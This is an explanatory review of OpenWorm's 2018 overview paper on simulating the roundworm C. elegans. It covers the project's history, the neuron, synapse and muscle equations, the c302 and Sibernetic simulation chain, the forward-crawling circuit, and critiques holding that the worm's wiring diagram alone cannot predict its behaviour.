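# OpenWorm's 2018 overview paper: what it reported, what it planned and what it left unsolved

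## The worm, the project and the aim of the paper

OpenWorm is a volunteer project to build a computer simulation of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and feeds on bacteria. The project's members want the worm's behaviour to come out of the simulation without anyone scripting it. In their design, the program computes the electrical state of individual cells, which drive simulated muscles that bend a simulated body. The worm has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, so it often serves as a test case for whether software can reproduce a brain.

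*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviews the project's first seven years and sets out its plans. It was published on 10 September 2018 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, and its 19 authors include three of the project's founders. They fairly call it a perspective, since it describes software, working methods and intentions and reports no new experiments on worms. It updates *OpenWorm* (2014), an overview by Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues.

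The journal issue followed a Royal Society meeting on 29 and 30 January 2018. According to the Royal Society's *Connectome to behaviour* (2018), the five organisers included John White, who had mapped the worm's nerve connections, and Stephen Larson, a founder of OpenWorm and the last author of the 2018 article. Thirty years after White published his map, the introduction to the issue, *Connectome to behaviour* (2018), describes predicting the worm's behaviour from that map as "an enduring challenge". Sarma and colleagues agree, noting that even simple crawling and swimming had not been fully explained.

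### The worm and its nervous system

Most individuals are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 somatic cells (all its cells except those that give rise to eggs and sperm), and the cellular makeup is the same from one animal to the next. Sydney Brenner, who made the worm a laboratory animal in the 1960s, picked it partly for this reason. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, adds that it breeds in three and a half days, lives well on a flat dish and suits genetic work. Even with so few cells, the worm searches for food, avoids toxins and can learn to associate a smell with a meal.

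A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals and passes signals on to other neurons or to muscles. There is a small voltage across the membrane that encloses it, because the concentrations of sodium, potassium, calcium and other ions differ between inside and outside. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in this membrane. When a pore opens, ions flow through and the voltage changes; many pores in turn open or close in response to the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations for this feedback in 1952. The central one is

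C · dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ (V − Eₖ)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from elsewhere. The sum runs over the kinds of ion channel in the cell. For each kind, Eₖ is the voltage at which its current stops, and gₖ is the ease with which ions pass, which rises and falls as the pores open and close. Further equations describe how fast they do so at each voltage. To apply a Hodgkin-Huxley model to a real neuron, then, a modeller has to know which channels the cell has, in what quantity, and how each kind behaves.

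The usual way to find out is the patch clamp, in which an experimenter presses a fine glass electrode against a cell and measures the current through its membrane. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, credit the method with millisecond precision, but it records from only one or a few cells at a time. In *C. elegans*, the experimenter must also cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, so the method can't be used on a worm that is moving freely.

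Neurons communicate at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, which acts on channels in the receiving cell and raises its voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). At a gap junction, electrical current passes directly from one cell into the other. Human neurons mostly signal in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses of voltage. The worm's neurons seem to rely more on graded synapses, which transmit continuously and in proportion to the voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some sensory and motor neurons in the worm fire all-or-nothing pulses carried by calcium, so the statement in OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* that worm neurons do not spike is too strong. Motor neurons send input to 95 muscle cells along the body wall, which bend the worm.

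The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which. White and his co-workers made theirs from electron microscope pictures of extremely thin slices of worm, following each neuron from one picture to the next. According to Emmons, they first bought a room-sized computer for the job, but it had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not do it, so White and the technician Eileen Southgate traced the neurons by hand on paper prints with coloured drafting pens. The work took 15 years. The finished diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions.

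The worm's wiring diagram is a composite, and Zanichelli and colleagues count three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male among its sources. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, point to a large gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the belly. For modellers, the more serious problem is that the diagram gives neither the strength of a connection nor its effect on the receiving cell. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, a companion article in the same issue, had no measured strengths when they simulated the circuit for crawling forwards, so they gave every synapse the same strength. According to Varshney and colleagues, a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may well not be sufficient.

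Brain emulation means software that reproduces a particular nervous system closely enough to behave as it does. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, add that the software must produce this behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. They use "simulation" for a model that only has to match the outputs, such as a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. Sarma and colleagues use "simulation" more broadly, for any running model of the worm's biology, and they aim for one that reproduces internal causes.

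### How OpenWorm began

OpenWorm started with a half-joking message on Twitter. On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, wrote to the account of the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that pooled data on mouse brains: "new year's resolution: simulate the whole C. elegans brain (302 neurons)!" Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, worked on the catalogue, and by August he was pitching the idea in public. According to OpenWorm's own history, Larson, Idili and Idili's colleague Matteo Cantarelli agreed on a Skype call in early January 2011 to start the project, and Larson came up with the name.

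Later that month Idili came across CyberElegans, a worm simulator that Andrey Palyanov had begun in 2007 and was developing with Sergey Khayrulin at the A.P. Ershov Institute in Novosibirsk. The Russians agreed at once to collaborate. This influenced the project's direction, because Palyanov's group had experience simulating a worm's muscles and body as well as its neurons, and went on to develop Sibernetic, OpenWorm's physics program.

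In 2014, OpenWorm raised money from the public through a Kickstarter campaign with a target of $120,000. With two hours left, Gleeson (2014), in *Very nearly there*, told the mailing list that the campaign was still a little over $6,000 short. It finished with $121,076, according to EarthSky's *Crowd-funded project aims to build world's first simulated organism* (2014). Backers could get access to WormSim, an early version of the worm in a web browser. EarthSky also quoted *The Economist*'s description of what the money was for, "an accurate, open-source, digital clone" of the animal. That goal is considerably more ambitious than the aim of the 2018 article.

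### What the paper proposes

By 2018 worm biologists had built detailed maps of the worm's nervous system, covering its synapses, neurotransmitters and neuropeptides (small signalling proteins). Theoretical biophysicists had written many mathematical models of parts of the animal. Sarma and colleagues argue that the maps have become too complicated to understand by reading them, and that the next step is to join the existing models into one running simulation. In their view, a model of the whole worm needs no more detail than the existing separate models.

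The main reason the OpenWorm team gives for a combined simulation is that it gets more value out of work the field has already done. Combining models and datasets also tests whether they fit together and shows where new measurements are needed. The team does not want to pool data for its own sake, because past efforts to do so have often left behind several redundant standards. Its precedent is a 2012 computer model of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, in which Jonathan Karr and colleagues combined models of the cell's separate processes.

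They also point to engineering, where designers test mechanisms in software before building them. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *OpenWorm*, an account of an OpenWorm open house in London, makes the same comparison with aircraft wings but concedes that biology is "a bit trickier". The difference is large, because worm modellers mostly don't know the strength of the synapses, whereas an aircraft designer knows the stiffness of the wing.

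Joining models together is difficult. Modellers simplify to answer one question, and Gleeson and Lung's group observe in the c302 article that those simplifications often make a model hard to use for another. They also say that nobody has yet determined how much detail a model of the neurons needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour. So the rule in the 2018 article is best read as a guide to where the project should stop adding detail. It leaves open whether a model built to that level would behave like a real worm.

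Sarma and colleagues choose the ion channel as the finest level of detail to model, partly with medicine in mind. Researchers could learn little about drugs from a simulation that left out the sodium, potassium and calcium currents on which neurotransmitters act. Most of the worm's ion channels also have counterparts in vertebrates, so findings about them may carry over. OpenWorm's models of how nerves drive muscles already depend on ion channels. Finally, Sarma and colleagues think this level of detail is feasible, so they see no need to use more abstract neurons. This last reason looks the weakest, because they acknowledge in the same article that patch-clamp data exist for only a small minority of the worm's channels.

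Any such choice leaves things out. Szigeti and colleagues had already given an example in their overview. Worms change speed when they find food, but this response depends on the neurotransmitter dopamine, so simulations without dopamine signalling will not show it. The worm also has more than 250 neuropeptides, and biologists knew little about how most of them affect other cells.

The decision to include a body is better justified. A nervous system produces behaviour only by moving something, and how a worm moves depends on its elasticity and on whether it is in water or on a gel. At the Royal Society meeting, Eduardo Izquierdo of Indiana University drew on different work to argue that behaviour comes from the nervous system together with constant feedback through the body and its surroundings. He specifies what the model worm should do, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for neural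 networks that do it, and then studies the solutions for hypotheses about the real animal. Sarma and colleagues instead want to build up from measured parts, so they have connected Sibernetic to c302, OpenWorm's program for generating models of the worm's neurons and muscles. They also mention that some artificial intelligence researchers expect feedback between sensing and movement to help machines learn from less data.

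The authors "can imagine" several applications once the platform is finished. A researcher could simulate a knockout, for instance by deleting every synapse to or from one cell, and watch what happens to the crawling. She could give the simulated worm the altered ion channels of a known mutant. She could also model a drug by its effect on particular channels, to look for new drugs or new uses for old ones. The authors present the simulation as an aid to thought and a source of hypotheses, to be used alongside experiments.

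### A research tool or a copy of a worm

OpenWorm's members have not always described their aim so modestly. In 2014, Szigeti and colleagues came close to the later position when they called a perfect simulation unfeasible and said they wanted a flexible tool with which different laboratories could build a family of worm models. But they also discussed a much harder standard, a version of the Turing test that the computer scientist David Harel had proposed for biology. In this test, an expert chooses the experimental conditions and the quantities to measure, receives unlabelled results from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to tell which is which. OpenWorm did not plan to run the test itself but offered technical support to anyone who wanted to.

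A year later, *The OpenWorm Project*, a conference abstract by Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015), set more ambitious long-term goals. The simulated worm's behaviour should be "statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms" in a variety of environments, and the simulation should be a faithful model of the worm's biology.

It makes sense to have both, because a model can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. In about 2004 a group at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that backed away from a simulated poke on the head. They did not know the strengths of the worm's neural connections, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find values that produced the right response. Such a model might pass a narrow test of behaviour and still be unreliable for predicting the effect of removing a particular neuron. Szigeti and colleagues had also said that a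 model that behaves identically to the worm is necessary for their purposes but not sufficient.

In 2018 Sarma and colleagues judged the platform by whether researchers would find it useful, and did not repeat the goal of indistinguishable behaviour. They still intended to compare the simulated worm's movements with videos of real ones, but as a check on the model. Usefulness is an easier standard to make progress towards, since a partial model can already be useful for some questions. It does not seem to have replaced the older ambition for good, because OpenWorm's current website gives "the world's first virtual organism" as the project's main goal and puts experiments in software second.

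Sarma and colleagues do not claim anywhere in the article to have emulated or uploaded a worm, although the idea that they had was already circulating. In December 2014, SelfAwarePatterns' *Worm brain uploaded into robot which then behaves like a worm* (2014) relayed a Singularity Hub story about a wheeled Lego robot that moved back and forth and avoided objects under the control of a simulated worm nervous system. Those behaviours are simple, and a connectome without connection strengths is not enough by itself to determine how a worm would respond. Sarma and colleagues present their own robot, a different machine with nine jointed segments, as a way to interest students and newcomers. They write that the detail so far in the simulation itself "is inadequate for biological research".

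## How the simulation turns neural activity into movement

The simulation, which Sarma and colleagues judged not detailed enough for research, is a chain of programs they call a simulation stack. Each program passes its output to the next. The chain starts with PyOpenWorm, a database of the worm's anatomy and wiring. A second program, c302, uses this information to build equations for the neurons and muscles. Solving these equations gives the voltage of every muscle cell and, from that, the amount of calcium inside it. Another program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium levels into forces that bend a simulated body of about 100,000 particles. The final output is the outline of the moving body, which researchers can in principle compare with video of real worms.

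OpenWorm had planned this for years. *Integration of predictive-corrective incompressible SPH and Hodgkin-Huxley based models* (Vella, Palyanov and colleagues, 2013) described joining the electrical models to a physics program that was still under development. By December 2018 a user could run the whole chain with a few commands, because David Lung, a co-author of both the overview and the c302 article, had packaged the programs for his diploma thesis at TU Wien, *OpenWorm: Design and Evaluation of Neural Circuits on the Virtual Worm* (2018). The package simulates only 15 milliseconds by default. A real worm takes about two seconds to complete one crawling wave, so seeing the simulated worm crawl requires a much longer run.

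### From database to network model

Facts about the worm are scattered across articles, spreadsheets and online databases, which often use different formats and terms. PyOpenWorm collects them so that another program can look them up in one place. It takes the names of neurons and muscles from the reference site WormBase, and cell types and neurotransmitters from WormAtlas. The wiring comes from White's map and a newer dataset. The project accepts only data with an original source, and automated tests check that each biological fact has the identifier of a published article. A modeller can therefore see where a number came from, though it may still be wrong for the cell she is modelling. Data on ion channels come from a separate subproject, ChannelWorm.

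c302 lets the user choose which cells to include, from a handful of neurons to all 302 plus the muscles, and how much detail to give them. The program then writes the model in NeuroML, a standard format for describing neurons, and the widely used simulator NEURON can solve the equations. In the c302 article, Gleeson and colleagues offer two versions of the connectome, and the user can switch between them by changing one setting.

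Neither version shows which synapses excite and which inhibit, so c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the neurotransmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise. Gleeson and colleagues call this rule a first approximation, and they had to depart from it in their own example, as described below.

There are four levels of detail, A to D, with some variants:

| Level | Model of each cell | Connections |
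|---|---|---|
| A | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Triggered by spikes |
| B | As A, plus a measure of how active the cell has been | Synapses triggered by spikes; electrical gap junctions |
| C | One compartment with ion channels | As B |
| C1 | As C | Graded synapses; electrical gap junctions |
| D | Several compartments with ion channels | As C |

A leaky integrate-and-fire cell adds up its input and loses some of it over time. When its voltage crosses a threshold, the cell spikes and resets. Cells at level C and above follow Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A cell with one compartment has the same voltage everywhere, but at level D the voltage can differ between the cell body and its branches. Level D also has a graded variant, D1. Lung argues that a single compartment is justified because worm neurons are very small and experimenters have found nearly uniform voltage in many of them.

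Level C1 matters most here because most of the worm's neurons seem to signal in a graded way. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document for the neural model, makes C1 the default and describes level A as suitable only for testing the wiring.

### The equations for neurons and synapses

At level C1 each neuron obeys a version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equation given earlier, in which the current from elsewhere has three parts:

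C · dV/dt = Σ gₖ (Eₖ − V) + Iₛ + Iⱼ + Iₓ

V, C, gₖ and Eₖ mean the same as before, and the sum again runs over the kinds of ion channel. Iₛ is the current from chemical synapses, Iⱼ the current from gap junctions, and Iₓ any current the modeller injects. A positive current raises the voltage.

c302 gives each neuron four kinds of channel. The parameter values here and in the rest of this subsection come from OpenWorm's 2026 document unless another source is named. The leak channel is always open and pulls the voltage towards −50 millivolts (mV). Two potassium channels, one slow and one fast, pull it towards −60 mV when they open, and a calcium channel pulls it up towards +40 mV. The sodium channels that produce spikes in human neurons are missing because, as Lung explains, the worm's neurons lack them.

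All 302 simulated neurons have the same four ion channels with the same properties. OpenWorm took these from a 2008 model of the worm's muscle by Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen, because there was little electrical data on the neurons themselves. The simulated neurons therefore behave electrically like small muscle cells and differ from one another only in their connections. This is a large simplification, since real neurons differ in which channels they have, and OpenWorm lists it among the model's known approximations.

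The current through a graded synapse depends on the voltages of both cells:

Iₛ = gₛ · s · (Eₛ − V)

ds/dt = r · σ · (1 − s) − s/τ

σ = 1 / (1 + exp((Vₜ − Vₚ)/δ))

In the first line, V is the voltage of the receiving cell, gₛ is the conductance of the synapse when fully open (0.09 nanosiemens, nS), and s is the fraction of the synapse that is open, between 0 and 1. Eₛ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell, so a high Eₛ makes the synapse excitatory and a low one makes it inhibitory. In the second line, s rises at a rate set by r (0.025 per millisecond) and σ, and decays over a time τ that depends on the synapse.

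The third line gives σ, which depends on the voltage Vₚ of the sending cell. Vₜ is the voltage at which σ reaches one half (0 mV), and δ sets how gradually it rises (5 mV). When the sending cell is at its starting voltage of −45 mV, σ is about 0.0001 and the synapse is practically shut. At −10 mV σ is 0.12, and at +10 mV it is 0.88. The synapse opens smoothly over this range, with no threshold at which the sending cell fires. (The 2026 document writes the first line as V − Eₛ, which would make excitatory synapses inhibit. This is probably a slip in the documentation, and Lung's thesis has the sign the right way round.)

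The equation for a gap junction is simpler:

Iⱼ = gⱼ · (Vₙ − V)

Here Vₙ is the neighbouring cell's voltage and gⱼ is the junction's conductance, 0.01 nS. Current flows from the higher-voltage cell to the lower-voltage one, which brings the two voltages closer together.

The guessed strength of a synapse matters because a single fully open synapse, at 0.09 nS, has over 20 times the conductance of the leak that holds the neuron near its resting voltage. The leak has a conductance of 0.005 millisiemens per square centimetre, and c302 treats the neuron as a sphere with a surface of about 78.5 square micrometres, which gives a leak of about 0.004 nS for the whole cell.

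As an illustration, if Eₛ is 0 mV and only the leak and this synapse carry current, the neuron's voltage settles at about −2 mV. If the synapse is a tenth as strong, the voltage settles at about −15 mV. This affects the next cell in the chain, because σ for the neuron's own synapses is 0.40 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The voltage-dependent potassium and calcium channels would change these figures, since either kind can reach a conductance of about 2.4 nS when fully open. But their values are borrowed too, so including the channels does not make the result more certain.

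Nobody had measured a conductance of 0.09 nS in a worm's synapse. One of the 2018 examples models a network of 20 neurons in the worm's throat. In that example, Gleeson and colleagues used 0.01 nS for each recorded contact between two cells, so a pair with 13 contacts had a conductance of 0.13 nS. OpenWorm's 2026 document instead lists a single value for all chemical synapses.

The neurons' parameters are no more certain. When Lung injected a current of 4 picoamperes into a neuron with the C1 parameters for 800 milliseconds, it fired rapid bursts, which a graded neuron should not do. He changed one parameter at a time, checking the output, until the response was smooth, and saved the result as a new set called C2. He warns that the new parameters are "most likely unrealistic", since quite different sets can produce the same output and only measurements on each type of neuron could show which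 is right. According to OpenWorm's 2026 document, C1 should nonetheless produce smooth voltage traces, which looks optimistic unless someone has changed the set since 2018.

### From calcium to a moving body

Muscle cells follow the same kind of equation as neurons, with parameters of their own. When a motor neuron excites a muscle, the muscle's voltage rises, its calcium channels open and calcium flows in. Lung gives the equation for the calcium as

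dc/dt = q · J/A − (c − c₀)/T

where c is the concentration of calcium in the cell and c₀ its resting level. J is the calcium current into the cell, A the cell's surface area, q a factor that converts current into concentration, and T the time over which the extra calcium disappears. In a real muscle calcium sets off contraction, and more calcium makes the contraction stronger. That is why c302 hands Sibernetic the calcium level of each muscle and not its voltage.

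*Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells* (Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson, 2018) describes the body that receives these signals. The body has an elastic outer wall under pressure from the fluid inside. The positions and shapes of the muscle cells come from microscope pictures. The muscles run along the body in four bundles, and the model divides each bundle into 24 units. The model therefore has 96 units for the worm's 95 muscles, which is why both numbers appear in OpenWorm's publications.

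The fluid is there because a worm has no bones, so its muscles need the pressure inside the body to pull against. Early OpenWorm prototypes had only masses and springs, and the project gave them up because they lacked this pressure, according to *DD001*, the design document for the body (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026). The adult worm model described there uses roughly 50,000 liquid particles, 40,000 elastic particles for the body wall and 10,000 for the surfaces around it. Springs connect neighbouring elastic particles. Calcium in a muscle stiffens that muscle's springs, so they pull harder on the body wall. The strongest pull is 2.7 billionths of a newton, within the range of 1.4 to 9.6 billionths measured in experiments.

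Sibernetic's method for moving the particles has a long name, predictive-corrective incompressible smoothed particle hydrodynamics. "Smoothed particle hydrodynamics" means that the program represents a fluid by particles and works out its properties at any point by averaging over the particles nearby. The density at particle i, for example, is

ρᵢ = Σ mⱼ · W(rᵢⱼ, h)

where mⱼ is the mass of particle j and rᵢⱼ its distance from i. W is a weight that shrinks with distance and reaches zero at the distance h, so only close neighbours count.

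Water hardly compresses, so the density should stay almost constant. The particles tend to bunch up, however, and a simple version of the method then produces false waves of pressure. The "predictive-corrective" part deals with this in a loop:

1. Predict where every particle will be after a very short time, given the present forces.
2. Work out the density at those predicted positions and how far it is from the density of water.
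3. Adjust the pressure to push particles apart where they are too crowded.
4. Repeat the prediction with the new pressure until the error is small enough, then move the particles.

Palyanov and Khayrulin say each step usually needs three to seven rounds of corrections to the whole body, and they want the final density error in the liquid to stay below 1%. Each step covers 20 millionths of a second, so five seconds of worm movement take 250,000 steps. This makes Sibernetic slow, but it can also model other animals. *From decision to action* describes how researchers later used it to simulate a swimming frog tadpole.

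The 2018 body moved at realistic speeds. Palyanov and Khayrulin's document lists the results next to measurements of real worms:

| | Simulated | Real worms |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed (mm/s) | 0.13–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Crawling frequency (Hz) | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength (mm) | 0.62–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Swimming speed (mm/s) | 0.26–0.41 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Swimming frequency (Hz) | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |

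The document also gives a swimming wavelength of about 0.46 mm for both simulated and real worms, but that figure is doubtful. Lung cites 2.1 mm for real worms, which better fits the C shape of a swimming worm. A worm one millimetre long with a wavelength of 0.46 mm would have two full bends along its body.

These results are evidence about the body but not the neurons, because Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson obtained crawling and swimming by choosing different patterns of muscle activity. Gleeson and colleagues confirmed in a 2021 conference poster that the crawling came from artificial sine waves travelling along the muscles. The match in frequency is therefore probably not much of an achievement, since whoever sets the waves also sets how often the body bends. Speed is a better test because it depends on how the body pushes against its surroundings.

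### The forward-crawling circuit

To find out whether neurons could supply such waves, Gleeson and colleagues used c302 to build a circuit for crawling forwards, at level C1. It has 39 of the worm's 302 neurons. Two of them, the left and right AVB neurons, are active whenever the worm moves forwards, and gap junctions connect them to 18 B-type motor neurons. Seven of these (DB1 to DB7) excite muscles on the back, and 11 (VB1 to VB11) excite muscles on the belly. The circuit's remaining 19 neurons are D-type motor neurons, which inhibit muscles. Six of them (DD) act on the back and 13 (VD) on the belly.

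A worm bends by contracting one side of its body while the other relaxes, so the two sides have to alternate. In the model, a DB neuron excites the muscles on the back and also excites the VD neurons, which relax the belly. It also inhibits the DD neurons, which would otherwise relax the back. The VB neurons do the reverse. c302's default rule for signs makes all synapses from DB neurons excitatory, because these neurons do not release GABA, so the modelers had to make the ones onto DD neurons inhibitory by hand. The paper describes these signs as preliminary assumptions that need experimental tests.

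The team made several other assumptions to get the circuit to work. The equal synapse strengths mentioned earlier applied even where the connectome records several contacts between two cells. The AVB neurons received a steady current for the whole run, in place of signals from the rest of the nervous system. The first two motor neurons in the chain, DB1 and VB1, received rhythmic pulses of current in place of input from a central pattern generator, a group of neurons that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. The model left out the neurons that control the head, so the team drove the first seven muscles of each bundle directly, 28 in all, with pulses timed to match the rest of the body.

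In a real worm, B-type neurons sense when the part of the body in front of them bends, which helps to pass the bend backwards. The simulated neurons had no body to sense, so Gleeson and colleagues also added excitatory links between neighbouring B-type neurons to imitate this effect.

In a five-second simulation, waves of activity travelled along the muscles from head to tail, alternating between the back and belly as in a crawling worm. One of the model's 96 muscle cells, MVL24, was inactive because it receives no input. Lung then passed the circuit's output to Sibernetic and reports that the simulated worm crawled forwards.

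A circuit with roughly the worm's wiring can pass a wave down the body once something starts it. That is a real result for a network of 39 neurons with uniform synapses, though the added links between neighbours may partly explain it. It is not evidence that the connectome generates the rhythm, because the modellers supplied the rhythm themselves. Worm biologists don't yet know where the rhythm comes from. Lung describes some earlier models with a pattern generator in the head and others without one, where the waves arise from the body's sense of stretch. He considers such competing models equally valid until experiments rule some of them out. OpenWorm's 2026 document calls the circuit "validated", which seems too strong for a demonstration that assumes one of the disputed answers.

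Even this result took a lot of adjustment by hand. Lung had earlier tried using an optimisation program to find the connection strengths in a smaller circuit, made up of the AVB neurons, the seven DB neurons and the muscles. He wanted the DB neurons to become active one after another, 10 milliseconds apart, from 115 to 175 milliseconds. After 2,000 attempts, they all became active between 139 and 147 milliseconds, almost together. The program did better when he let it change only the connections among the neurons, but the last two neurons still became active in the wrong order. A further run got the muscles to the right frequency, but their later spikes were unevenly timed, and Lung went back to adjusting the connections to the muscles by trial and error. Given this difficulty with nine neurons, fitting all 302 without more measurements looks very hard.

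### Input by hand, signals in one direction

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the combined system. The first is that the activity of the neurons at the start of the chain is "set manually". In the crawling circuit, the modellers choose which cells receive current (AVB, DB1 and VB1) and when, so the simulated worm does not start to crawl in response to the smell of food or a touch.

The second limit is that signals ran only from c302 to Sibernetic. The neurons activated the muscles, which moved the body, but nothing that happened to the body reached the neurons, although the team was working on a return path. If the simulated worm ran into an obstacle, its muscles would keep receiving the same commands. The commands would also stay the same if it moved from gel to water, where a real worm switches from crawling to the faster, wider bends of swimming. A modeller who wanted a swimming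 worm therefore had to supply a different pattern.

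## What the paper counts as achieved and what it says was missing

Sarma and colleagues report the chain of programs, which anyone could download as prototype code, as their main scientific achievement. They also count as achievements the articles that team members and collaborators wrote for the same journal issue. Besides c302 and the body, these articles cover Geppetto (a platform for running and viewing models in a web browser), a method for measuring worm behaviour from video, and a system for checking models against experiments.

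Most of the table of recent achievements concerns the organisation. It includes the Royal Society meeting, two conference workshops in 2017, weekly office hours for newcomers and online journal clubs. The table and the text also give these numbers:

| | OpenWorm in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 90, from 16 countries |
| Code | 8,612,788 lines in 51 programming languages, in 63 repositories |
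| Slack (group chat) | 171 members, of whom 43 were active each week |
| Training badges | 16 on offer, 51 earned since the start |
| Mailing list | 1,600 members |
| Academic partners | Six laboratories in four countries |

Volunteers earn a badge by learning a specific skill, such as the basics of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and answering test questions. OpenWorm also had two side projects, the teaching robot and DevoWorm, which models how the worm's embryo develops.

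OpenWorm had no central funding. In 2016 it became a US non-profit, the OpenWorm Foundation, with a board of directors and a scientific advisory board. It had no formal way of assigning roles, and experienced volunteers tended to take the lead. A task could wait for months until someone with the right skills came along.

These figures measure the project's activity, not how closely the simulated worm resembles a real one. The line count is especially hard to interpret. It comes to about 96,000 lines per contributor, so much of it is probably data, automatically generated files or code from elsewhere. The 43 weekly Slack users are a better guide to the project's size.

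Sarma and colleagues argue that the infrastructure had to come first, because many of the components need building only once and the whole field can then reuse them. This is reasonable, and it also suited the project's volunteers. Many were professional software engineers, who could write a database from home but couldn't do patch-clamp experiments on worms there.

### The missing channel models

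People often asked the project when it would be able to turn the simulation on. Sarma and colleagues answer that the code to do so already exists. They say the key remaining task is to finish the Hodgkin-Huxley models of the worm's ion channels so that neurons and muscles behave realistically. After that, they expect the platform to be detailed enough to interest researchers.

This was the job of ChannelWorm, the subproject for ion channels. In a simple Hodgkin-Huxley model, three equations describe one kind of channel:

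g = G · m

dm/dt = (m∞ − m)/τ

m∞ = 1 / (1 + exp((V½ − V)/a))

Here g is the total conductance of the cell's channels of this kind, G is its value when every pore is open, and m is the fraction of pores open. At a fixed voltage V, m moves towards the value m∞, and τ sets how long this takes. V½ is the voltage at which half the pores end up open, and a sets how gradually the open fraction changes with voltage around V½. A modeller needs values for V½, a and τ, and gets them from experiments that hold the voltage at several levels and record the current at each.

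Those recordings mostly exist as plots in published articles. ChannelWorm's contributors digitise the plots by hand, and a genetic algorithm then searches for parameters that reproduce the curves. This type of algorithm starts with many random sets of parameters and calculates the current each would produce. It keeps the sets that come closest to the data, mixes and slightly alters them to make new ones, and repeats. ChannelWorm writes the finished model in NeuroML, as c302 does.

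Most of the worm's channels, however, had no patch-clamp data to digitise, so the team planned to use data on related channels from other organisms. A related channel may open at a different voltage. If a is 5 millivolts, for example, an error of 10 millivolts in V½ can put 50% of the pores open in the model when only 12% are open in the worm. The borrowed models are therefore educated guesses, and only recordings from the worm could show how accurate they are.

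Even a complete set of channel models would leave many free parameters, numbers the simulation needs but nobody has measured. One is G, which depends on how many channels a cell has, so it can differ between neurons with the same kind of channel. Synapse strengths are also unknown. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and want to fill them using optimisation programs.

### Testing the code and testing the worm

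Sarma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. A unit test checks that software does what its programmer intended. One of OpenWorm's unit tests checks that a user can add an entry to the PyOpenWorm database and then remove it. A simulation could pass every unit test and still have muscles that behave nothing like a worm's. A model validation test compares a model's output with experimental data. OpenWorm writes these with SciUnit, a Python library, and applies the kinds of statistical test that a researcher would use when building the same model.

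By 2018 OpenWorm had unit tests in all its subprojects, but the validation tests were still in progress. The team was writing them for the individual channel models, and Sarma and colleagues give no scores. Nor do they report any numerical comparison of the simulated worm's movements with videos of real ones. The realistic speeds in Palyanov and Khayrulin's document do not fill this gap, because artificial waves of muscle activity produced them. (OpenWorm now states that it has validated its simulated crawling against measurements of real worms.)

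Such comparisons matter because, according to the project's FAQ, OpenWorm's simulation will be complete when it fits all available data on worm behaviour. The 2018 article gives no figure for the fit, so readers cannot tell how far along the project was.

### Why a wiring diagram may not be enough

The plan to finish the channel models does not address an earlier objection. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (jefftk, 2011), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted David Dalrymple, who was working on a separate worm project at MIT. Dalrymple compared the connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. To find out what the components do, he wanted to stimulate individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded.

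Kaufman also wrote to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in brain emulation. Hayworth replied that David Hall, who was in charge of WormAtlas, had suggested that nobody spend time simulating the worm from the existing data. Biologists did not even know whether many synapses excite or inhibit.

Kaufman took the argument further in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (jefftk, 2014), noting that worms can learn to associate a certain temperature with food without growing new neurons or connections. He concluded that the strengths of their connections must change, so a simulation with fixed strengths cannot learn. As a test, he proposed training two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scanning and simulating both. He would consider it good progress towards uploading if each simulated worm responded as its original had.

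The point about strengths and signs applies directly to c302, where both are guesses, and a finished ChannelWorm would have supplied neither. Better channel models were probably necessary, but it was too optimistic to expect them to be enough for realistic neurons and muscles. The point about learning is less damaging to the aims of 2018, because a model with fixed strengths could still help to explain a few seconds of crawling or the effects of a missing neuron, and Sarma and colleagues did not propose to copy an individual worm.

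### Measuring the connections in living worms

Experimenters at Princeton later did much of what Dalrymple had called for. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms with two added features: a protein that lets light activate a neuron, and another that glows more brightly as calcium rises in an active neuron. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others respond. From 113 worms they obtained data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. (An earlier conference abstract, *A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation*, has the lower figure of 10,438 pairs.)

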